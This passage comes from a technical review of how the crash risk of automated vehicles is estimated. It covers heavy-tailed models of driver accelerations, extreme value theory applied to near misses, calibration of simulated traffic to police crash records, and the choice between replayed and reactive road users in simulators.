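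They advise testing first whether the tail is heavy. The best estimator they tried could usually detect a heavy tail from 10,000 observations, although it could not rank tails by heaviness. If the tail is heavy, engineers should collect well over n/p observations or allow for a serious underestimate. Engineers can also calculate the highest failure probability over all the tails they consider plausible.

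### A power law for drivers' accelerations

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, looked for a curve that describes both ordinary and extreme driving. Their data on human drivers include highD (drone recordings of 110,000 vehicles on German motorways) and CitySim (roads in the United States and China). For automated driving, they used Waymo and Argoverse 2 recordings and several experiments with adaptive cruise control.

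A neural network predicts the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, based on the previous 2.4 seconds. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted acceleration, divided by the predicted standard deviation. Chen and colleagues propose that the probability of a residual larger than s, in either direction, is

δ(s) = (1 + s/a)^(−1/|k|)

where a sets the scale and |k| sets the heaviness of the tail. With a fixed at 5, |k| averaged 0.21 for both human and automated driving, which corresponds to a tail index of about 4.8.

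Residuals beyond five predicted standard deviations were on average 71,000 times as common as a Gaussian predicts. They were 12 to 27 times as common as under a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and 3.5 to 8 times as common as under a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. They were on average 0.88 times as common as the power law predicts. This is strong evidence against the standard Gaussian, but the power law had an advantage over all the other curves because it had two parameters fitted to each dataset and they had none. The study's log-likelihood scores don't help to choose between the curves, because the formula averages over the model's curve without using the data. As a result, the Gaussian gets exactly the same score on every dataset.

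Chen and colleagues then simulated traffic in which every vehicle draws its acceleration from one of the models. With Gaussian residuals, the human-driven traffic had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. The human rate they use for comparison, about 2 crashes per million miles, would have produced about 71. With the power law, the crash rate was 3.1 per million miles. Simulated automated vehicles crashed 1.3 times per million miles, against a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0.

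The match with human crash rates is encouraging, especially as nobody tuned the model to crash statistics, but it is imprecise. The reported test statistic of 0.88 implies that the power-law simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and had about four crashes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8 to 8 crashes per million miles. The human crash rate also comes from US statistics, while the simulated traffic is based on German motorways.

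The two simulations differ in spread as well as in the shape of the tail. The Gaussian model has a standard deviation of 1. The published parameters for forward acceleration imply standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.9 at five of the six German sites and an infinite one at the sixth. A Gaussian fitted to the same residuals would have been wider and might have produced some crashes. With an infinite standard deviation, the model will sometimes draw accelerations that no car can reach, unless the simulator limits them.

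### From near misses to a crash probability

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates rare extremes from less extreme observations. Engineers first used it to decide how large a load a structure must withstand. Its central result for this purpose, which Hoffmann and Börner (2019), in *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment*, summarise, is that for a broad class of distributions the amounts by which values exceed a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. Engineers can apply this to a disturbance, such as hard braking, or directly to how close the agent comes to crashing. The second approach has four steps:

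1. **Choose a measure of closeness that has a definite value at contact.** Time to collision (TTC) reaches zero. The brake threat number is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking available, and above 1 the driver can no longer prevent the collision by braking.
2. **Choose a threshold u and keep the most extreme value of each event that exceeds it.** A low threshold lets ordinary driving distort the fit, while a high one leaves too few events. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describes the usual practice of looking for the lowest threshold above which the estimated shape of the tail stays constant, and notes that this often relies on experience.
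3. **Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses.** It has a scale σ, which describes their typical size, and a shape ξ, which describes how quickly the tail falls.
4. **Read off the probability of reaching the contact value c.**

The last step uses the formula

P(contact) = ζ · [1 + ξ(c − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

where ζ is the share of events that exceed the threshold. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and ξ = 1/α. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes ζ · exp(−(c − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at u + σ/|ξ|, and nothing beyond that point can happen. For TTC, engineers change the sign so that dangerous values are the largest, as *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* does, and set c = 0. Chen and colleagues' power law is the same curve with the threshold at zero and ξ = |k|.

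Suppose a fleet records 10,000 events in which a car closes on the one ahead. In 100 of them the brake threat number exceeds 0.5, so ζ = 0.01. With a scale of 0.06 and contact at 1, the estimated crash probability depends on the shape as follows:

| Shape ξ | Expected events above 0.7 | Estimated crashes per million events |
|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | 1.4 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.7 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
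| 0.1 | 5.6 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 74 |

With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If the best estimate is zero, the data are compatible with both −0.1 and 0.1, but the estimated crash probabilities for those values differ by a factor of about 140,000. The recorded near misses can't show which value is right, because the expected numbers of events above 0.7 are only 1.7 and 5.6, respectively. In practice, a higher estimate of ξ tends to come with a lower estimate of σ, which narrows the range of crash probabilities somewhat but leaves it very wide.

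Small samples can also bias the result. Hoffmann and Börner studied the level that financial losses exceed once in 1,000 cases. In their example with 100 data points and a shape parameter of 0.25, the estimated level was on average 13 percent too high. This bias arose even though they assumed the generalised Pareto distribution was exactly right, and it grew with heavier tails or fewer data points.

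The estimate also depends on the choice of measure. A method that searches for dangerous simulations only needs the measure to rank them correctly, but as Åsljung points out, extreme value theory also uses the values themselves. 1/TTC ranks events in the same order as negated TTC, but it is infinite at contact, so a generalised Pareto fit to it would give a crash probability of zero, whatever the data. Situations with the same value must also be equally dangerous, but a TTC of one second is much more dangerous for a fast car on ice than for a slow one on a dry road.

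### Comparisons with recorded crashes

Road-safety researchers have used the method for two decades to estimate crash rates without waiting for crashes. Songchitruksa's dissertation, *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, applied it to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. It used eight-hour recordings to measure post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a junction has one such collision a year, estimating the rate from eight hours of data means extrapolating to about 1,100 times the recorded period. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* used the same measure for 4,189 lane changes and related the results to lane-change crashes.

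For vehicle testing, the most direct comparison is *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017). It used 250,000 kilometres of human driving and found that the estimated frequency of rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics. An earlier comparison of near-miss measures had favoured a measure based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable over one based on the collision itself.

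The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, reports that two ways of fitting the model gave different results. When the fit used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers. That may be correct, but it means that either result could be explained. We also can't use the drivers' own crash record to tell which result is right, because at the US highway rate of one crash per 479,000 miles, only about 0.3 crashes would be expected in 250,000 kilometres.

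More recent work has improved the data and automated the fitting. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applied the brake threat number to Volvo field data, chose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once, and reported the mean time between failures with confidence intervals. Automating the choice of threshold makes it repeatable but doesn't show that the tail keeps the same shape all the way to contact. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used perception data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on six urban road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

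*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequency better than regression on the number of conflicts. That supports using extreme value methods to compare roads, but a safety case for an agent needs an accurate absolute rate, which is harder to get. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce field testing of driver assistance and automated driving. They found that every approach had missing links or other substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace field tests.

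### Crashes that do not begin as near misses

All these estimates assume that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when a driver follows too closely, brakes late and stops with little room to spare. A slightly longer delay would have caused a collision, and the distribution of delays indicates how often delays that long occur.

The assumption fails when the driver is inattentive. In most recorded near misses, someone noticed the danger and reacted. A driver looking at a phone may not brake at all, so the event can go from ordinary driving to a crash without resembling the near misses used in the fit. If the drivers in the example above are inattentive in one event in 10,000, and one in ten of those events ends in a crash, inattention adds 10 crashes per million events to the 2.4 that the exponential fit predicts. The 10,000 recorded events would contain about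 one case of inattention, probably without a crash.

The curve may instead predict too many crashes if drivers brake harder or swerve as the danger grows, because most near misses then stop well short of contact. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating the Unseen* that many events with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that in an emergency some drivers brake while others swerve or freeze. They argue that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking dangers but not for estimating absolute risk, and that extreme value theory relies on assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify.

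An automated vehicle can miss a hazard, as can a driver who never looks. If its perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, a brake threat number calculated from that system's output stays at zero while the car drives towards them. The most dangerous events may therefore be absent from the near-miss data. In *TRUST-ME*, a report on the project behind the Volvo-related studies of 2017, Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) acknowledge that the effect of sensor errors still needed investigation. They had also tested the method only on rear-end collisions and human drivers. Independent sensors, such as roadside cameras, could reveal near misses that the vehicle itself did not register.

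Researchers can test the assumption by comparing the causes of crashes and near misses. If drivers were looking away in half of the crashes but only a tenth of the near misses, a single curve cannot describe both. Suitable data are scarce. SHRP2, a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, captured only one to two thousand crashes, according to Li and colleagues, and most were minor. Where the causes differ, engineers can extrapolate from near misses to estimate how often late reactions cause crashes. They can estimate crashes from missed hazards separately, by multiplying how often the driver or the perception system misses a hazard by the chance that the miss leads to a crash.

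## Calibrating simulated traffic to human crash records

Police crash records include crashes that near misses can't predict, such as those caused by drivers who never looked. Researchers can use these records to adjust a traffic simulation. They first run it with only simulated human drivers and compare its crashes per mile with the recorded rate. If the rates differ, they change how often the simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes and run the simulation again. Once the rates agree, they add the agent under test and measure its crash rate.

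Calibrating simulated traffic to human crash records helps to show whether a high crash rate, such as the one crash per 4,500 miles in the table-based highway traffic, is due to the agent or to the traffic around it. However, many different kinds of bad driving can produce the same human crash rate, and an automated car may cope much better with some than others.

### Letting a few conflicts through

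In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) built NeuralNDE, a model of traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 supplied the crash statistics.

A behaviour network, which is a Transformer, moves the vehicles. Every 0.4 seconds, it uses all vehicles' movements over the last two seconds to predict a Gaussian distribution for each vehicle's next positions, and the simulator samples from these distributions. Nearly all the network's training data show normal driving, so it is inaccurate in dangerous situations and, on its own, produces far too many crashes.

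A second network, the safety mapping network, removes these crashes. If two vehicles would overlap at the next step, it changes their movements as if a force were pushing them apart, which reduces the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. The third part, the conflict critic, lets some of the predicted crashes happen, with a probability that depends on the type of crash.

Yan and colleagues tuned these probabilities in two steps. They first used one acceptance probability for all crash types and updated it after each round of simulation:

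new probability = old probability × recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate

If an acceptance probability of 0.1 gives 5 crashes per 10,000 kilometres and the recorded rate is 1.21, the next value is 0.024. The result was then multiplied, for each crash type, by that type's share of recorded crashes divided by its share of simulated crashes. If angle crashes make up 30 percent of simulated crashes but 45 percent of recorded ones, their acceptance probability rises by half.

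Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with the recorded 1.21. The mix of crash types and the severity of the crashes were close to those in the police reports. For near misses, the researchers compared 100 hours of simulation with the recordings, and the distributions of post-encroachment times and of distances between vehicles below 10 metres both matched well.

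The critic acts only one step before contact and doesn't represent a cause, such as a driver looking at a phone. Its probabilities also come from conflicts between simulated humans. An automated car that brakes earlier or stops in unexpected places will get into different conflicts, and the calibration can't be used to tell how many of those should end in a crash.

### Making drivers overlook each other

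A later method from the same research group, presented in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models drivers' mistakes directly. It starts with simulated drivers who follow standard car-following and lane-changing formulas. These formulas are designed to avoid crashes, so the researchers add human error by giving every driver a small probability, at each time step, of neglecting one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time. A driver who neglects a car in the roundabout may pull out in front of it, and one who neglects the car ahead may run into it.

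The types of error come from a study of crash causes, which attributes 41 percent of crashes to recognition errors (such as inattention), 33 percent to decision errors, 11 percent to poor vehicle control and 7 percent to sleep-related factors. Each error i has a base probability, which the calibration multiplies by a factor Iᵢ. The predicted frequency of crash type k is then

R̂ₖ = Aₖ₁ · I₁ + Aₖ₂ · I₂ + …

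where Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k. The researchers choose the factors that minimise the total absolute difference between the predicted and recorded frequencies, with each factor between 0.5 and 2. This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

The formula assumes that the number of crashes an error causes rises in proportion to the error's probability, which holds only for small changes. For example, if a crash requires two drivers to make a mistake at once, doubling both error probabilities makes that crash four times as common. The researchers therefore run the simulation again with the new probabilities, recalculate the factors, and repeat until the crash frequencies settle.

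*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Mcity, a University of Michigan test track with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations resembled that in Ann Arbor.

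The target of 3.00 crashes per million miles may be too low for Mcity. It seems to be an average for all of Michigan, including long stretches of road without junctions, whereas Mcity has many junctions close together. The roundabout used for NeuralNDE has a recorded rate equivalent to about 195 crashes per million miles, 65 times the target. That roundabout is unusually dangerous, but a network of intersections and roundabouts should probably have more crashes per mile than the state average. If so, the calibration makes the simulated drivers too careful, and the agent's estimated crash rate will be too low.

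### Two crash rates for Autoware

Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in this traffic. They gave it the true positions of all surrounding objects, so perception errors could not cause crashes. They ran about 3,500 episodes, each ending after one lap of the route or at a crash, and used importance sampling to estimate a rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In some of the crashes, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and didn't slow down for a car that was forcing its way in.

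An earlier test produced a rate of 4.16 per thousand miles. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) described the open-source traffic simulator that both studies used. They also gave Autoware true object positions. The table compares the two set-ups.

| | Sun and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of dangerous events | "Adversities", each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability | Drivers neglect a nearby vehicle for a time |
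| Human crashes per million miles, for comparison | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Test episodes | About 6,000 | About 3,500 |
| Autoware crashes per thousand miles | 4.16 | 3.01 |
| Autoware rate relative to human rate | About 2,000 times | About 1,000 times |

An adversity might, for example, make a driver fail to brake when the car ahead is within 20 metres and at least 5 m/s slower. Several things changed between the two Autoware estimates, so the difference in their rates doesn't show that the software improved or that one traffic model is more realistic. A controlled comparison would run the same version of Autoware on the same route and change only the traffic model. Most of the change in the relative rate comes from the human figure, which rose by 61 percent, while the Autoware rate fell by 28 percent.

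The two studies may share some runs, since both report 936 hours of computing on the same type of cloud machine. The figure of 3.01 predates the 2026 papers and appears in an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). That version excluded episodes where the simulator or Autoware behaved abnormally, for example when Autoware got stuck. This exclusion could explain the smaller number of episodes.

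In both versions, Autoware also passed six of 14 separate scenario tests, but not the same six. In 2025 it failed the tests with a car cutting in or drifting over from the next lane, and passed those for turning left across traffic and entering a roundabout. In 2026 all four results were reversed. The researchers had changed how they generated the test cases, and the software may have changed too. The crash rate is exactly 3.01 in both versions, so the 2026 figure was probably carried over from 2025 rather than measured again.

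### What was fitted and what was predicted

The close match between 2.93 and 3.00 shows that the calibration worked, but it is not evidence that the model can predict crashes. Liu and colleagues adjusted the error probabilities until the crash rate, crash types and crash locations agreed with the records. A model with the wrong driver errors could match the records equally well.

| Model | Result | Status |
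|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDE | Crash rate and crash types | Fitted to police reports |
| NeuralNDE | Crash severity | Not tuned directly |
| NeuralNDE | Near-miss distances and post-encroachment times | Not tuned directly, but the behaviour network learned from recordings of the same roundabout |
| Liu and colleagues | Human crash rate, types and locations | Fitted to crash records |
| Liu and colleagues | Traffic density, speeds and waiting times | No recorded data for comparison |
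| Liu and colleagues | Autoware crash rate | Predicted, with no road data for comparison |

NeuralNDE's match on near misses is the strongest evidence in the table. The safety mapping network turns most predicted crashes into near misses, so it could easily have produced too many near misses or the wrong kind. The match on severity is weaker evidence because severity depends partly on crash type, so a model with the right shares of angle and rear-end crashes will also get part of the severity distribution right.

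### Different errors behind the same crash rate

Let eᵢ be the number of times per million miles that other drivers make error i. Let hᵢ be the probability that a human driver who meets this error crashes, and gᵢ the same probability for the agent. Then

human crash rate = e₁ · h₁ + e₂ · h₂ + …

agent crash rate = e₁ · g₁ + e₂ · g₂ + …

Crash records give the total in the first line, but the second line requires the separate values of e. The records don't determine those values, because many combinations give the same total.

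Suppose other drivers make two kinds of error, stopping hard for no good reason and cutting in too closely. A human driver who meets either one crashes 1 time in 100. The agent reacts quickly but brakes gently, so it crashes in 1 of 20 hard stops but only 1 of 1,000 cut-ins.

| Per million miles | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stops | 200 | 50 |
| Close cut-ins | 100 | 250 |
| Human crashes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
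| Agent crashes | 10.1 | 2.75 |

The agent is more than three times as dangerous as a human driver under the first mixture, but slightly safer under the second. Fitting crash types as well would not help to choose between the mixtures, because both errors result in rear-end crashes. The limits on the adjustment factors would not help either. If the base model has 100 hard stops and 200 cut-ins, both mixtures are within a factor of two of it, and nothing in the linear programme favours one over the other.

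An autonomous agent may realistically brake more gently than human drivers do. In one of the 2025 scenario tests, a car turned left in front of Autoware, and avoiding it required braking at more than 4.3 m/s². Liu and colleagues found that Autoware braked at no more than 3 m/s² and hit the car. Rear-end crashes also have several causes. The crash model in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation* (Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues, 2024) includes glances away from the road, weak braking and short following distances.

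The study of crash causes can't supply the missing values because it gives each error's share of crashes, not how often drivers make the error. An error that other drivers nearly always compensate for will cause few crashes even if it is very common. Such errors matter most for a poor agent. Suppose drivers make a minor mistake 30,000 times per million miles, and a human who encounters it crashes 1 time in 10,000. Humans would then have 3 crashes per million miles. An agent that crashes 1 time in 10 would have 3,000, which is close to Autoware's estimated rate. If the 3 human crashes came from 300 serious mistakes instead, no agent could have more than 300 crashes from those mistakes.

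Since Autoware crashes about 1,000 times as often as the simulated humans, nearly all its crashes must happen in situations that a simulated human would get through without crashing or never enter. Human crash records contain almost no information about how common those situations are. Autoware's estimated crash rate could therefore be wrong by a large factor, although it would have to be about 1,000 times too high for Autoware to be as safe as a human driver.

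Ordinary traffic models have the same problem. Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, point out that if a simulated road has too little congestion, either the driving behaviour or the number of cars may be wrong, and an error in one can partly hide an error in the other. They also argue that much supposedly automatic calibration depends on manual choices that researchers rarely document, such as which parameters to adjust and over what range.

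### Crashes missing from the records

NeuralNDE counts any overlap between two vehicles as a crash, but the crash rate it is calibrated to match comes from police reports, and drivers don't report every minor collision. If police record half of all collisions, a model that matches the police total will have half as many collisions as real traffic. The simulated drivers will make too few mistakes, and the agent's estimated crash rate will be about half what it should be. The ratio of the agent's crash rate to that of the simulated drivers may still be roughly right, because the same definition of a crash applies to both.

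Missing reports distort a fitted model more when they affect some crash types more than others. Suppose police record 90 percent of angle crashes but only 40 percent of rear-end crashes, which are often milder. A model fitted to the reports will understate rear-end crashes by 60 percent but angle crashes by only 10 percent. This would favour an agent that other cars often hit from behind. Sun and colleagues describe a crash in which a car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a stop and then moved off so slowly that the car behind ran into it.

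Detailed crash databases leave out even more. In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) used a US database limited to crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed and a German one limited to crashes with injuries. They added naturalistic driving data, which include minor crashes, and weighted the combined data to represent rear-end crashes of all severities in the United States.

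Researchers who calibrate to police reports could apply a similar filter to the simulation by estimating the chance that police record a crash at each impact speed, then weighting each simulated crash by that chance. Liu and colleagues already group Autoware's crashes by the speed difference at impact, with the mildest group below 5 mph, so adding the filter would take little extra work.

### Testing with data held back from the calibration

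Crash records from a different place are a harder test of a calibrated model than another year of records from the same roads. A model with the wrong mixture of errors would probably predict the next year's total on those roads about as well as a model with the right mixture. Researchers could calibrate the error probabilities at intersections and then predict crashes at roundabouts, or calibrate them at one roundabout and predict another's crash rate without further tuning.

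The last few seconds before a crash can distinguish errors that produce the same type of crash. In the example above, a hard stop begins with both cars in the same lane and the front one braking, while a cut-in begins with the cars in different lanes. Wu and colleagues used speeds from vehicles' event recorders, which typically cover the five seconds before impact, and the change in a vehicle's speed during the crash. They note that studies of simulated traffic usually don't show that their crashes resemble real ones in such details, and they offer their own set of synthetic rear-end crashes as a benchmark for that comparison.

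Researchers can also count the errors directly, including those that don't lead to a crash. In 100,000 miles of recordings, the first mixture predicts 20 unnecessary hard stops and the second predicts 5, so even a modest dataset would probably show which is more accurate. Neither mixture is likely to produce a crash over that distance.

The closest test before deployment would use crash records from the many cars with automatic emergency braking, which already brake differently from human drivers. These records show how the crash rate changes when braking changes but the surrounding traffic stays the same. If a model calibrated only on cars without automatic emergency braking predicts the crash rate of cars with it, the model's mixture of errors is probably close to correct, at least for the crashes that braking can prevent.

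## Choosing replayed or reactive road users

Calibrated traffic models generate a whole scene from scratch. Engineers often start from a recorded scene instead and put the agent in the place of the car that made the recording. They then have to decide what the other road users do when the agent drives differently from the recorded driver. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe three kinds of test for nuPlan, a simulator and dataset with 1,282 hours of driving in four cities:

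- **Open-loop testing.** The car follows its recorded path whatever the planner (the software that chooses path and speed) decides, and engineers compare the planned path with the human's. This assumes that the agent's choices have no consequences, even for its own position.
- **Closed-loop testing with log replay.** The agent drives, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This assumes that nobody would have acted differently.
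- **Closed-loop testing with reactive road users.** The agent drives, and a model moves the others in response. This assumes that people respond as the model does.

Open-loop testing can't provide a failure rate, because the planner doesn't control the car and so can't crash it. Open-loop scores are also a poor guide to how well a planner drives. In nuPlan's open-loop test, UrbanDriver, a planner trained to imitate humans, scored 0.90 out of 1, while a simple rule-based planner scored 0.30. In closed-loop tests with log replay, the rule-based planner scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68.

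Log replay is also a disturbance model, although an extreme one. It gives the recorded movement a probability of 1 at every step, whatever the agent has done.

### A crash caused by the replay

Suppose two cars approach a junction at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. In the recording, the front car brakes at 3 m/s² and the driver behind does the same one second later, so they stop 5 metres apart. Engineers then replace the front car with an agent that brakes at 2 m/s², starting three seconds earlier than the recorded car did. The replayed follower continues at 15 m/s for four seconds after the agent starts braking, which reduces the gap to 4 metres. It then brakes as recorded, but hits the agent about half a second later at a relative speed of about 7.5 m/s. A driver who responded to the agent after one second and also braked at 2 m/s² would have stopped 5 metres behind it.

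The test therefore penalises the agent for being more cautious than the human. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on training planners, points out that a stationary agent can have the same problem.

*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested one planner with both kinds of traffic. The planner had 60 rear collisions with log replay and 2 with learned reactive road users. The reactive traffic also exposed a real fault that replay had hidden. The planner was too passive in 124 cases, up from 32 with replay, partly because it was waiting for the car behind to move. A replayed car behind moves off on schedule, but a reactive one waits for the car in front, so neither moves.

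### A crash prevented by an obliging driver

Reactive traffic can lead to the opposite error, a failure rate that is too low, if the simulated drivers respond faster or more reliably than real ones. Suppose the agent changes lane at 15 m/s, 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s. If the driver behind responds instantly, braking at 1.25 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver must brake at 5 m/s². A driver who looks away for two seconds hits the agent before braking.

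nuPlan's reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula mentioned earlier. It sets a car's acceleration a from its speed v, the gap g to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δv:

a = A · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/g)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + v · Δv / (2√(A · b)))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, A the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable braking rate, T the preferred time gap and s₀ the minimum distance. The driver brakes when the gap is much smaller than the desired gap s*. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulator built from recorded scenes, uses A = 2 m/s², b = 3 m/s², T = 1.2 seconds and s₀ = 2.5 metres. With these values and a desired speed of 20 m/s, the car behind in the lane-change example would brake at 44 m/s², more than four times the acceleration of gravity. The formula has no reaction time and no limit on braking. Engineers can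 add a limit, but the simulated driver would still always be paying attention.

Karnchanachari and colleagues' IDM cars keep to the centre of their lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording, so even a test labelled "reactive" can include a pedestrian who walks into a stationary car.

Researchers disagree about whether IDM cars yield too readily. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) calls them "overly accommodating" and says that replayed road users appear far more aggressive than real ones. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that IDM cars force their way through junctions without yielding. Both descriptions fit the IDM formula, in which a car responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. IDM traffic will tend to make the failure rate too low for an agent that cuts in and too high for one that crosses other cars' paths.

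### Learned road users and realism scores

Learned road users are controlled by neural networks fitted to recordings, and can yield, change lanes and steer around obstacles. Small errors can build up, as in the driving models described earlier. Chang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* that after a few steps the simulated cars could leave the road or move jerkily.

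The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public competition for such models. Each model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. Montali and colleagues define realism as matching the distribution of real driving, so ideally they would calculate

score = average of −log q(recorded future | recorded past)

where q is the model's probability and a lower score is better. A whole scene has too many variables for this, so the challenge compares separate features. As *UniMM* (2025) lists them, they include speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, time to collision, collisions and leaving the road. For each feature, the organisers use the 32 simulations to estimate how probable the recorded value was. They then combine the results into a weighted score, where higher is better.

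Such a score mostly reflects common behaviour, for three reasons. First, it averages over recorded scenes, nearly all of them uneventful, so it has the same weakness as the average log-likelihood of a fitted model. Second, the 32 simulations of each scene contain almost no information about rare events. If a model's drivers crash once in 10,000 simulations, 99.7 percent of scenes will contain no crash, so the score will barely distinguish that model from one whose drivers never crash. Third, the model under evaluation controls the automated vehicle as well, so its simulated drivers never have to respond to a vehicle that another system controls.

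The scores also vary little between very different models. SUMO, a rule-based simulator whose drivers avoid accidents by design, scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). SMART, a leading learned model, scored 0.755 in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). That study also trained drivers among copies of themselves, with some human data to keep them realistic. These drivers scored lower than SMART, at 0.725, although they collided less and completed more of their tasks.

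### Testing reactions directly

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated road users respond when the automated vehicle departs from the recording. They used a planner to generate alternative paths for the vehicle in nuPlan scenes, filtered the paths with rules and checked the remaining ones by hand. The final set has 2,636 scenes. In 937 the vehicle mainly changes its speed, in 900 its position across the road, and in 799 its direction, for example by taking a different turn.

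The vehicle then followed the new path while log replay or one of six learned models controlled the surrounding traffic. Zhang and colleagues counted the road users that were at fault for hitting the vehicle. They measured realism separately, with each model controlling all the vehicles.

| Traffic | At-fault collisions with the vehicle, per scene | Realism of motion (higher is better) | Acceleration beyond physical limits |
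|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 | – | 0.2% |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.272 | 10.9% |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.298 | 0.01% |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.6% |
| CATK | 0.143 | 0.365 | 10.3% |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.351 | 9.7% |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.365 | 3.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic models don't necessarily react better. MTR supports this, since it has the lowest realism but less than a quarter of CTG's collisions. Their comparison of CATK with SMART is much weaker evidence, because the two differ by only about two collisions across all 2,636 scenes. The three most realistic models also had the fewest collisions, so realism had some predictive value, but it did not show how much worse these models would do with a vehicle they didn't control. Their collision counts were 11 to 15 times higher when that vehicle followed new paths than in the realism test, although Zhang and colleagues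 had chosen those paths to cause conflicts.

That choice also explains why log replay produced a collision in 83 percent of scenes, and the figure does not mean that replay fails this often in ordinary tests. The benchmark does not penalize yielding too much, so a model whose cars all stopped whenever the vehicle came near could score very well on collisions. SMART and CATK often exceeded the acceleration limits, so some models may have avoided collisions by braking or accelerating in ways no real car can.

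### How many replay collisions are the planner's fault

Li and colleagues used AETHER to run four planners in 656 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair had the same starting conditions, but one used log replay for the traffic. In the other, each recorded vehicle followed its original path and speed until something blocked it, then braked according to the IDM and afterward caught up with its recorded timing. They counted a collision as the planner's fault unless the agent was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

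| Simulations with a collision | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the planner's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The planner's fault | 113 | 139 |

In log replay, 98 percent of the collisions that were not the planner's fault were rear-end crashes. Only 6 percent followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so most resembled the junction example, in which the agent slows gently and the replayed car behind doesn't respond.

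The paper's abstract also claims that log replay undercounts collisions caused by the planner. The evidence for this is weak because the increase from 113 to 139 is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 10, which includes zero. The reactive mode can also add vehicles to keep at least five moving near the agent, which gives the planner more vehicles to collide with.

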